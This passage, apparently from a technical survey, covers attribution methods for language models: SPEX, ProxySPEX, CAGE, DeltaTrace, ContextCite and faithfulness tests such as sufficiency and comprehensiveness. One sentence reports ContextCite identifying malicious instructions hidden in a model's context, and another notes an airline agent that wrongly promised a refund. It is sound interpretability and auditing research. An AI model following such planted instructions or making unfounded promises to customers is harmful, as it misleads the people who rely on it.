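where f̄ is the average output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. They used a sentiment classifier on film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two question-answering datasets. SPEX was up to 20 per cent better than methods that score single words. On short texts, it was about as good as the best methods that test every combination.

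This measure is a clear improvement because it compares the explanation with the model instead of with human labels. But a random mask hides about half the words, so R² mostly reflects the model's behaviour on badly damaged text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", only a quarter of the masks leave both "never" and "fails" visible. A formula could predict the model's output on the damaged versions well and still be inaccurate near the original sentence.

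SPEX did find the double negative in that sentence. Methods for single words gave "never" and "fails" a positive attribution each, which hides that either word without the other would sound negative. In another example, the researchers changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, then wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and the researchers suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely. The interaction fits this explanation, but they didn't test it, for example by describing the same situation with a train and a switch.

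### ProxySPEX: using small interactions to find large ones

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used a second regularity to reduce the number. They looked at the largest coefficients for 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When an interaction between several words was among them, on average more than 80 per cent of the sets with one word fewer were too. For "not very good", this would mean that "not good", "very good" and "not very" mostly have large coefficients as well.

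A decision tree suits this structure because it splits the data on one word at a time. ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the text and runs the language model on them. It then trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, to predict the model's outputs. The trees serve as a proxy that takes less computation to run than the model. ProxySPEX extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests. It can also re-estimate the coefficients it kept from the original data if that improves the predictions.

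ProxySPEX, a method from Butler and colleagues, needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. It was only about three times as fast for the sentiment classifier, and five times as fast for a model of images and text. The experiments used about 6,900 to 27,700 runs for a 400-word review. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear formula without interactions. The linear formula stopped improving as the number of runs grew, as one would expect if its remaining error came from interactions.

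They also applied the method to attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering history questions. They switched off random sets of heads, fitted the formula to the measured accuracy, and used it to choose which heads to keep. The reduced models were more accurate on new questions than those chosen with single-head scores. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a much larger part of the formula for the last three layers than for the first three. The approach could therefore help find hidden units that compensate for one another, which single erasures miss.

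The trees fail when a large interaction has no smaller interactions among the same inputs. In one test, they poorly predicted an artificial function built from ten random sets of five inputs, even though it was as sparse as SPEX requires. If a word matters only in combination with four others, splitting on that word alone does not improve the tree's predictions, so the fitting procedure does not favour it as a first split. Natural language may contain few such cases, but a password or a code that works only when complete would be one.

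### Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

The interaction between "not" and "good" depended on whether "very" was present, so a single number for a pair requires an average over the other words. For two words i and j and a set T of other words, the interaction is

Δ(T) = s(T with i and j) − s(T with i) − s(T with j) + s(T)

The Banzhaf interaction gives every set T the same weight. Most sets contain about half of the other words, so it mostly reflects texts with about half of those words masked. The Shapley interaction gives every size of T the same total weight, so nearly complete and nearly empty texts count for more. When "very" is the only other word, both interactions equal −3.25, the average of −3 and −3.5. They can differ in a long text, so a display should be labelled with the one it shows.

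*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improved on the tree approach with a program called ProxySHAP. Reading Fourier coefficients from a tree can take time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth. ProxySHAP instead computes the interactions directly from the tree's leaves, which was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast. The speedup matters less for a large language model, because most of the time goes into running the model.

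ProxySPEX explains the trees, which may differ from the model, and the second change addresses this. When functions are added together, their interactions add too. The model equals the trees plus an error, so one can compute the trees' interactions exactly and add an estimate of the error's interactions. With enough runs, the total approaches the model's true interactions.

The drawback of the correction is that the estimate is noisy. For Shapley interactions among k words, the variance can grow with nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs far exceeds nᵏ⁻¹. In tests with 60 to 72 inputs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and didn't improve the result. The uncorrected version is therefore the sensible choice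 for most texts longer than a sentence or two, even though it keeps the trees' errors.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression-based method, often by a factor of ten or more. Most datasets were tables of numbers or categories, and for many of those the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based proxy. The advantage also held for other types of model, including language models. The tests with more than 1,000 inputs used no text, so they don't show how well the method works on long documents.

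These tests also show that discarding small coefficients can cause errors. The version of ProxySPEX tested kept enough coefficients to account for 95 per cent of the sum of their squares. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent hardly helped on the insurance dataset COIL2000, where ProxySPEX still discarded more than 48 per cent of the coefficients. Squaring makes small values look negligible. If one coefficient is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01, the small ones account for about 1 per cent of the sum of squares, but together they add up to as much as the large one. An interaction value can be a sum over many coefficients, so discarding the small ones can make it very inaccurate even when the formula predicts the model's outputs well.

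## Mapping the inputs behind generated text

A classifier produces one output per text, so a single row of coloured words can explain it. A text generator produces an output for every token it writes, and each output has its own map, so the display becomes a grid of inputs against outputs. Each token also becomes an input for later tokens, so the grid has to cover earlier outputs as well as the prompt.

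### Two early grids

In their 2015 paper, Li and colleagues drew such a grid for a sequence-to-sequence network, which turns an input sentence into a vector and then generates an output sentence from it word by word. They trained the network to copy its input, using 4 million English sentences with an average of 22.5 words. At each output step, they computed the derivatives for every preceding word and averaged their sizes over the word's 1,000 coordinates.

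The grid lined up the two sentences. When the network was about to write "hate", the part of the input around "hate" had high saliency, and the same was true of "movie", "plot" and "boring". But the input's saliency faded as the output grew longer. By the time the network reached "boring", the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", had more saliency than "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues concluded that the input gradually loses influence and the network relies more on which words usually follow one another.

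The grid doesn't quite support that conclusion. "The plot is" could just as well continue with "interesting", so a network that reliably copies the right word must be getting it from the input. The low saliency shows only that a tiny change to the input word would have little effect.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for making such grids and shows a similar one for a newer translation model. The model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", wrongly changing "her job" to "his job". The values come from gradient times input, and the totals in the table are sums of the printed values.

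| Dutch word being written | The | teacher | loses | her | job | *All English words* | *All earlier Dutch words* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.57 | – |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

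The English words' share falls here too, partly because each new Dutch word has more Dutch words before it to share the credit. The grid can also hide indirect influence. In the row for the wrong pronoun, "zijn", "teacher" receives only 0.03, but the model had already translated it as "leraar", a male teacher, which receives 0.13 in the full grid. The English noun may therefore have influenced the pronoun through the Dutch one.

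### Why the prompt can look unimportant

The problem is worse in long answers. Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 apples. He buys 4 more. He eats 2. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7. 7 − 2 = 5. The answer is 5." To write the final "5", the model only has to copy the previous one. A map of that token would highlight "7 − 2 = 5" and leave the numbers in the prompt pale, although the answer depends on all three.

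The map correctly shows the prompt's direct effect on each token. The model computes each token's probability, p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), from the prompt x and the tokens already written. It writes a token by choosing one item from a vocabulary, and a gradient cannot pass back through that choice, so the derivative with respect to the prompt treats the earlier part of the answer as fixed. Erasing a prompt sentence has the same limitation if the analyst leaves the model's working in place.

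Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution goes to the model's own words in answers of at most 16 tokens to 120 factual questions. On average, the tokens already generated received 29 per cent of the attribution, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to an attention sink at the start. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such an attribution map that the prompt hardly mattered.

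A map that leaves out the generated tokens still misses the prompt's indirect influence through them. When Nguyen kept those tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. But the new scores still describe what the prompt adds once the earlier part of the answer is in place.

### Passing influence back through the answer

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace indirect influence with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It takes any attribution method for single predictions and applies it to each generated token or sentence, scoring the prompt and the text generated before it. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences on each generated item sum to 1.

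The table applies this to Tom's apples with invented numbers. Each of the first three rows shows what directly influenced one generated sentence.

| Sentence to explain | Tom has 3 apples. | He buys 4 more. | He eats 2. | How many are left? | 3 + 4 = 7. | 7 − 2 = 5. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7. | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 7 − 2 = 5. | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | – |
| The answer is 5. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
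| The answer is 5. (CAGE) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.36 | – | – |

A plain map of "The answer is 5." includes only the prompt's direct influence, so it attributes the sentence only to the question. CAGE also distributes the 0.8 attributed to "7 − 2 = 5." among the sentences that influenced it. Half of that goes to "3 + 4 = 7.", and 0.4 of that half goes to "Tom has 3 apples.", which therefore receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

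In matrix form, with the direct influences in A and the identity matrix I, the total influences are

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The term A² contains the paths with one item in between, A³ those with two, and so on. The paper also gives a formula for a single row, but as written it leaves out paths with more than one item in between. It would give "Tom has 3 apples." a value of zero, so a program should use the matrix formula. To explain several generated sentences together, one adds their rows of Y.

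CAGE passes on a sentence's influences as a whole, so if the model writes two facts in one sentence and later uses only one of them, the sources of both receive credit. Working with tokens instead of sentences would reduce this problem but take more computation. The shares also have to sum to 1, even if the model would have written the same answer from memory without the prompt, so a CAGE map can't show that the prompt was irrelevant.

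### How much the graph improves the map

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three tasks. In Facts, the model lists three of nine claims from the prompt. In MorehopQA, it answers questions that require several facts from a long passage. In the third task, it solves arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added.

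The main test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the probability curve is better. A second version also uses the sizes of the attributions. Over both versions, CAGE improved on the plain map by an average of 11 per cent on MorehopQA and Facts and 16 per cent on arithmetic. The table shows the areas for Qwen 3 8B in the main test, with the plain map before the arrow and CAGE after it.

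| Attribution method | MorehopQA | Facts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Erasing sentences, change in all word probabilities | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
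| Replacing text with another model's predictions | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Erasing sentences, change in the output's probability | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE had the smaller area in every comparison. The gain was large for the last two starting methods and often negligible for the others. The test checks only the ranking of the prompt sentences, so it doesn't show whether the influence followed the paths in the graph.

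The paper's headline gain of 40 per cent is in the coverage measure in the last column, where higher is better. Coverage is the proportion of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. A model need not use the relevant sentences equally, so coverage is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

Walker and Ewetz defend the normalisation by showing that without it, scores can explode and negative scores can flip sign repeatedly as they pass through the graph. On 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B, removing the division raised the area from 0.186 to 0.212 for erasure maps but lowered it from 0.351 to 0.346 for attention times integrated gradients, so the normalisation doesn't always help. The normalisation also prevents a CAGE map from showing which sentences counted against the answer.

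### Whole responses and long conversations

Another solution is to explain the whole response instead of its last sentence. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so "Tom has 3 apples." gets credit for making "3 + 4 = 7." more likely. The resulting map shows which inputs influenced the whole response, and these may differ from the ones that determined the final answer.

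Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. They divide the difference in log-probability among those tokens. In the backward pass, they replace the derivative of each operation with the slope between its values in the two runs, (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀), where a is the input and h the output. This avoids saturation, so in toy scorer B each word of praise would receive 1, as with integrated gradients. The attributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured difference.

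On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the smallest area in the deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. Its main rival was FlashTrace, which *Tracing the Evidence* describes as following influence back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps. On a set of mathematics problems, the areas were 0.232 for DeltaTrace and 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks in which the model had to look up several different keys in a long text, but not on the three in which it had to find several values of a single key. The comparison did not include CAGE.

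With AI agents, the intermediate text may stretch over many turns of a conversation. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline agent that promised a full refund from travel insurance. A single attribution pass traced this promise to the previous turn, which only confirmed that the booking had been cancelled. Their program finds the three most relevant earlier turns and repeats the search from each until it reaches a message from the user or the system. When a relevant turn is a tool's result, the search continues from the turn that called the tool. With four open models, a single pass found 11–38 per cent of the original sources, while the repeated search found 82–94 per cent.

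The program needs only the transcript, so an open model can analyse a conversation that a closed model produced. But the attributions then describe how the open model processes the text and can't establish what the closed model relied on. Language models produced the benchmark's correct answers, and people checked a sample. The high scores show that the program can find where information came from, which is useful for an audit, but they don't show that it can find what caused the output.

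### ContextCite

When a model's internals are unavailable, the analyst has to change the prompt and see what happens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with sentences from the documents a model has in its prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep or remove each sentence at random, and repeat this to get, say, 32 versions of the context.
2. For each version, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
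3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which sentences are present. The weights are the attributions.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which works because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for an example with 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would take 98 runs. Random removal also handles simple redundancy better than leave-one-out. In scorer B, an ordinary linear fit to all four combinations would give each word a weight of 1, because removing either word lowers the score when the other is already missing. A linear formula cannot show interactions. SPEX can, but it requires much more computation.

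ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on three tasks and two small models. Attention came close to it on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95 per cent of the time.

ContextCite doesn't need gradients or activations, but it needs the probability of a given response, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. When it explains a single statement, it also keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, so for "The answer is 5." it could miss Tom's apples, just as a gradient map does.

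### Services that return only text

If a service returns only text, the analyst can remove sentences from the input, have the model answer again and compare the new text with the old. This captures indirect influence because the model also rewrites its working. Without "He eats 2.", it would probably answer 7. However, the wording can vary from run to run, and the analyst has to choose a measure of similarity between texts.

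This approach also takes many runs. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) put the number at 1,000 queries per prompt for a version of LIME, an older method that fits a linear formula to the results of random removals. Their alternative uses about 20,000 queries to collect examples of the model's behaviour. They train one network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, and a second to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen response sentence. After that, a map needs no further queries, so the method uses fewer queries in total than LIME after 20 prompts.

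To test the selection method, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then regenerated each biography twice, once from only the selected facts and once from only the remaining ones, and compared how well each version preserved the target sentence. The table shows the difference between the two, so higher is better. The last column uses the probability of the original sentence instead of newly generated text.

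| How the facts were selected | New text implies the sentence | Similarity of meaning | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, from generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The trained networks did better than chance and better than prompting the model directly, but LIME beat them on all three measures, and simple word matching beat them on two. Word matching has an advantage when the output mostly restates the input, so it might do worse on other tasks. Still, the method's main benefit is that it needs little computation per prompt. Its networks mostly learn which sentences go together, and a prompt sentence can match a response without having influenced it. Random removal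 is a better choice for someone with only a few prompts to explain.

In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't query the language model. It adds up the GloVe vectors of the prompt's words, removes one word at a time and measures how the direction, length and individual coordinates of the sum change. The word's importance is the product of these three measures. Because the calculation doesn't involve the language model, a prompt gets the same map whichever model responds and whatever it writes. The method also ignores word order, so the words in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same scores.

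The paper reports no test of whether the scores match any model's behaviour, and its worked example is inconsistent. For a seven-word prompt, it lists direction scores above 0.5 for five words, which would mean removing any one of them turns the total vector by more than a right angle. The seven vectors produced by removing each word in turn must add up to six times the original total, which is impossible with the directions and lengths listed. VISTA may be a quick way to highlight unusual words in a prompt, but it provides no evidence about what influenced a response.

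### Making a map

For open models, Inseq is a practical place to start. The user loads a model with a chosen attribution method, enters a prompt and displays the resulting grid. The 2023 paper describes version 0.4.0, which includes gradients, integrated gradients, attention weights, LIME and erasure. Inseq can also explain a user-supplied text instead of the model's own output, contrast two possible outputs, and show each token's probability under its column. Like other grids, Inseq's grid shows direct influence, but it can supply the table of scores that CAGE needs.

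It is best to start with a specific claim in the output, such as the final number or a doubtful sentence, and then decide whether to map its direct influences, its indirect ones or the influences on the whole response. The choice of score also affects the map. Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.57 between maps of a token's logit and maps of the same token's log-probability.

Scoring individual words suits translations and short prompts, where a single word may explain an error. Scoring whole sentences suits long documents because it needs fewer runs and produces a map that is easier to read and less cluttered by formatting. In an analysis of generated reasoning, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly whitespace, punctuation and words from the question. Hiding these tokens would make the map look more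 sensible but remove much of what the method found.

**How to combine token scores.** Sums and averages can rank sentences differently. If a 20-token sentence scores 0.01 per token and a four-token sentence scores 0.04 per token, the long sentence has the higher sum, 0.20 against 0.16, but the short one has the higher average. Sums are appropriate when the scores are shares of a total, as in DeltaTrace and integrated gradients. Walker and Ewetz use averages, which stop long sentences from ranking high just because they are long. Tang and colleagues give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, which suits a search for one decisive source but ignores support spread over several sentences.

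Scoring an existing response takes one pass through the model, while generating a new one takes one pass per token. The table's count of model runs for CAGE assumes that each run scores all the later sentences at once.

| Method | What the model must provide | Runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | Internal activations | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| CAGE with sentence erasure | Probabilities for a supplied text | About one per sentence in the prompt and the response |
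| ContextCite | Probabilities for a supplied text | 32 to 256 |
| LIME from generated text | Text | Up to 1,000 new responses |
| Rezaee and colleagues' networks | Text | None, after about 20,000 for training |

Computing integrated gradients with more steps doesn't always produce a better map. Nguyen computed them for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The attributions should add up to the change in score, but the median error was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. The model's choice of sub-networks changed abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the gradient does not capture such changes. Keeping the choice fixed lowered the error to 17 per cent at 200 steps.

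A few runs are worth saving to check the finished map. The analyst can remove the top-ranked sentence and have the model answer several times from the start, then repeat the test with a low-ranked sentence of similar length removed instead. If only the first removal changes the claim, the ranking has some support. If neither does, the model may have found the information elsewhere in the prompt or known it from training.

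## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

Most tests of faithfulness remove words according to a map's ranking and check whether the model's output changes as the map implies. Many of the comparisons in the preceding sections relied on these tests, so the tests' flaws affect how we judge nearly every method. Other tests randomise the model's weights, plant a cue that the model has to use, or compare maps with one another.

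### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let e be the set of words that a map marks as important, and p the probability of the label the model predicts for the full text x. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(e alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without e)

If the marked words are enough for the prediction, sufficiency is close to zero, so lower is better. If they include everything the prediction depends on, removing them lowers the prediction's probability a lot, so higher comprehensiveness is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces both terms to a 2020 paper by DeYoung and colleagues.

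The toy scorers show how the measures behave. A score s for "positive" becomes a probability through 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

| Text and predicted label | Words marked | Full text | Marked words alone | Without marked words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good", negative | "not" | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "not good", negative | "good" | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
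| "great" and "wonderful", positive | "great" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| "great" and "wonderful", positive | both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |

For "not good", marking "not" scores well on both measures. In the redundant review, marking "great" alone gives perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" keeps the score high when "great" is removed. Marking every word would give perfect sufficiency for any text, so a fair comparison must fix the number of marked words. Hase and colleagues average over several sizes, keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens for sufficiency and removing the same shares for comprehensiveness.

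Papers differ on whether a high or low score is good, so readers may need to check the definitions. For example, Rezaee and colleagues define sufficiency for generated text as how much of the target sentence remains, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good in their tables.

### Tests that are themselves erasures

Both measures come from erasing words, so they favour maps made by erasing words. *Double Trouble* found that each kind of map did best when the test removed words in the same way as the map. CAGE won all 40 of Walker and Ewetz's tests, but those tests also rely on erasure. The results are good evidence that CAGE predicts the effects of deleting sentences, and weaker evidence for anything else.

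These tests also use unnatural inputs. A text reduced to 5 per cent of its tokens is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the model's response may depend on the random seed. When Hase and colleagues trained models on erased texts as well as normal ones, the scores changed a great deal. With this training, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search was lower on all five datasets in their main comparison, by up to 24 points. They conclude that ordinary models are easier to "explain" by these measures partly because odd fragments can push their confidence towards 0 or 1.

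*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the altered inputs those interventions produce. By this definition, an erasure test on an ordinary classifier would not establish faithfulness, however well the map did, because the classifier's training did not cover inputs with words erased.

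Completeness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Some researchers use it, checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods with completeness built in pass this test automatically, even though their maps change with the baseline.

### Searching for the words with the best score

Hase and colleagues also compared methods of choosing the words, giving each a similar amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. They tested the methods on 500 texts from each of the five datasets, using both ordinary BERT models and models trained on erased texts, making ten comparisons for each measure.

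One of the methods was LIME, whose word scores are the weights of a linear formula fitted to random erasures. Random search, which is much simpler, draws random sets of words of the permitted size, computes the test measure for each and keeps the best. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets, repeatedly tries a neighbouring set and moves to it if the measure improves.

The table gives results for ordinary BERT models in percentage points. In BoolQ, the model answers yes/no questions about a passage.

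| Method | SNLI, sufficiency | SNLI, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 16.8 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 87.4 | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 88.0 | −1.2 | 72.8 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10 comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points, but LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 10. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It had the best sufficiency in all 10 comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in 9.

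The comparison favours the search methods, however, because they compute the test measure hundreds of times and report the best result, while LIME and integrated gradients rank the words without using it. The experiment shows that LIME's top words are often far from the best-scoring set, but a search method's high score is little evidence that its words explain anything.

A set found in this way supports the narrow claim that these words alone keep the prediction at this probability, which anyone can check by running the model. It is a poorer account of how the model handled the full text. When Feng and colleagues reduced a question to "did", the model became more confident, which gives a sufficiency of −0.13 and makes "did" an excellent explanation by this measure. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about clinical trials, the sets from parallel local search made ordinary models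 21 points more confident, on average, than the full text did. Part of this rise may be legitimate, because the search also drops words that count against the prediction, but the measure can't distinguish that effect from a model's odd behaviour on fragments.

Hase and colleagues recommend optimising the measures only for models trained on texts with words erased, because these models have learned how to treat fragments. This answers the objection about unnatural inputs, but several very different sets of words may still score almost equally well, and the search returns only one. The set it returns also depends on whether it optimises sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A display of such a set should therefore be labelled with the measure and the number of words allowed, and the set's score on the measure used to choose it should not count as evidence that it is faithful.

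### Soft tests and the number of words kept

Removing the top-ranked words ignores how large their scores are. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of the two tests that use the scores themselves, which range from 0 to 1. For sufficiency, the program keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise sets it to zero, so a word that scores 0.8 is kept in about 80 per cent of trials. For comprehensiveness, the score is the probability that the program removes the word.

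The tests then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D(keeping)) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(removing) / D₀

Higher is better for both, unlike in the original definitions.

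*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in these tests. When a map has high scores throughout, the test keeps more of the text, so the output changes less and sufficiency looks better. The table shows the uncorrected results for IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vectors to zero, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

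| Map | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency, apparently because they kept about four times as many words as most of the gradient methods. They had no such advantage on comprehensiveness.

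The correction makes every map keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 60 per cent of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which keep 42 per cent and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random trials each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

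Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. When the model is about to write a token, the method computes the gradient of that token's logit with respect to each coordinate c of an attention layer's output. An input token i then receives

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ wc · λᵢ · vᵢc)

where wc is the gradient, vᵢc is the token's value vector at that coordinate, and the sum runs over the coordinates. The weight λᵢ is the similarity between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Using it in place of the softmax weight spreads the scores over more tokens. The method adds up the results from several layers. It takes 0.32 seconds per IMDb review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for value zeroing, but like other maps that discard negative values, it can't show evidence against the output.

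The next table shows the corrected scores, averaged over two sentiment datasets, BoolQ and two text-generation tasks. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with slopes between a baseline and the real input, much as DeltaTrace does. ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's method, replaces words with another model's suggestions and measures how the output changes.

| Map | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Llama, comprehensiveness without BoolQ | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
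|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.549 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.543 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
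| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.476 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

With the correction, random scores have the lowest sufficiency on both models, as they should, and no method clearly wins. The comprehensiveness results are harder to trust. Attention, value zeroing and ReAGent all average below random scores with Llama, and random scores are the best of all nine on the Treebank sentences with Mistral, at 0.466.

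Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ. All nine methods score above 1.5 on BoolQ with Llama, which means that removing some of the words moved the output further than blanking the entire input. Such scores probably reflect the model's odd response to damaged text more than the quality of the maps. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and attention come first and Grad-ELLM is fourth. Huang and Chan also used the evaluation measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage over methods with default settings.

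Even after the correction, most maps beat random scores only over part of the range. On the Treebank with Llama, most beat them on sufficiency when the expected share of words kept was about 50 to 65 per cent, and some beat them on comprehensiveness once the share removed reached 60 per cent. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs a lot of context or the maps put their top words in the wrong order. But in older tests that delete or insert words strictly by rank, random scores came last with Llama, so the maps' rankings contain some information. The soft tests are harder to pass because the sizes of the scores must also be right.

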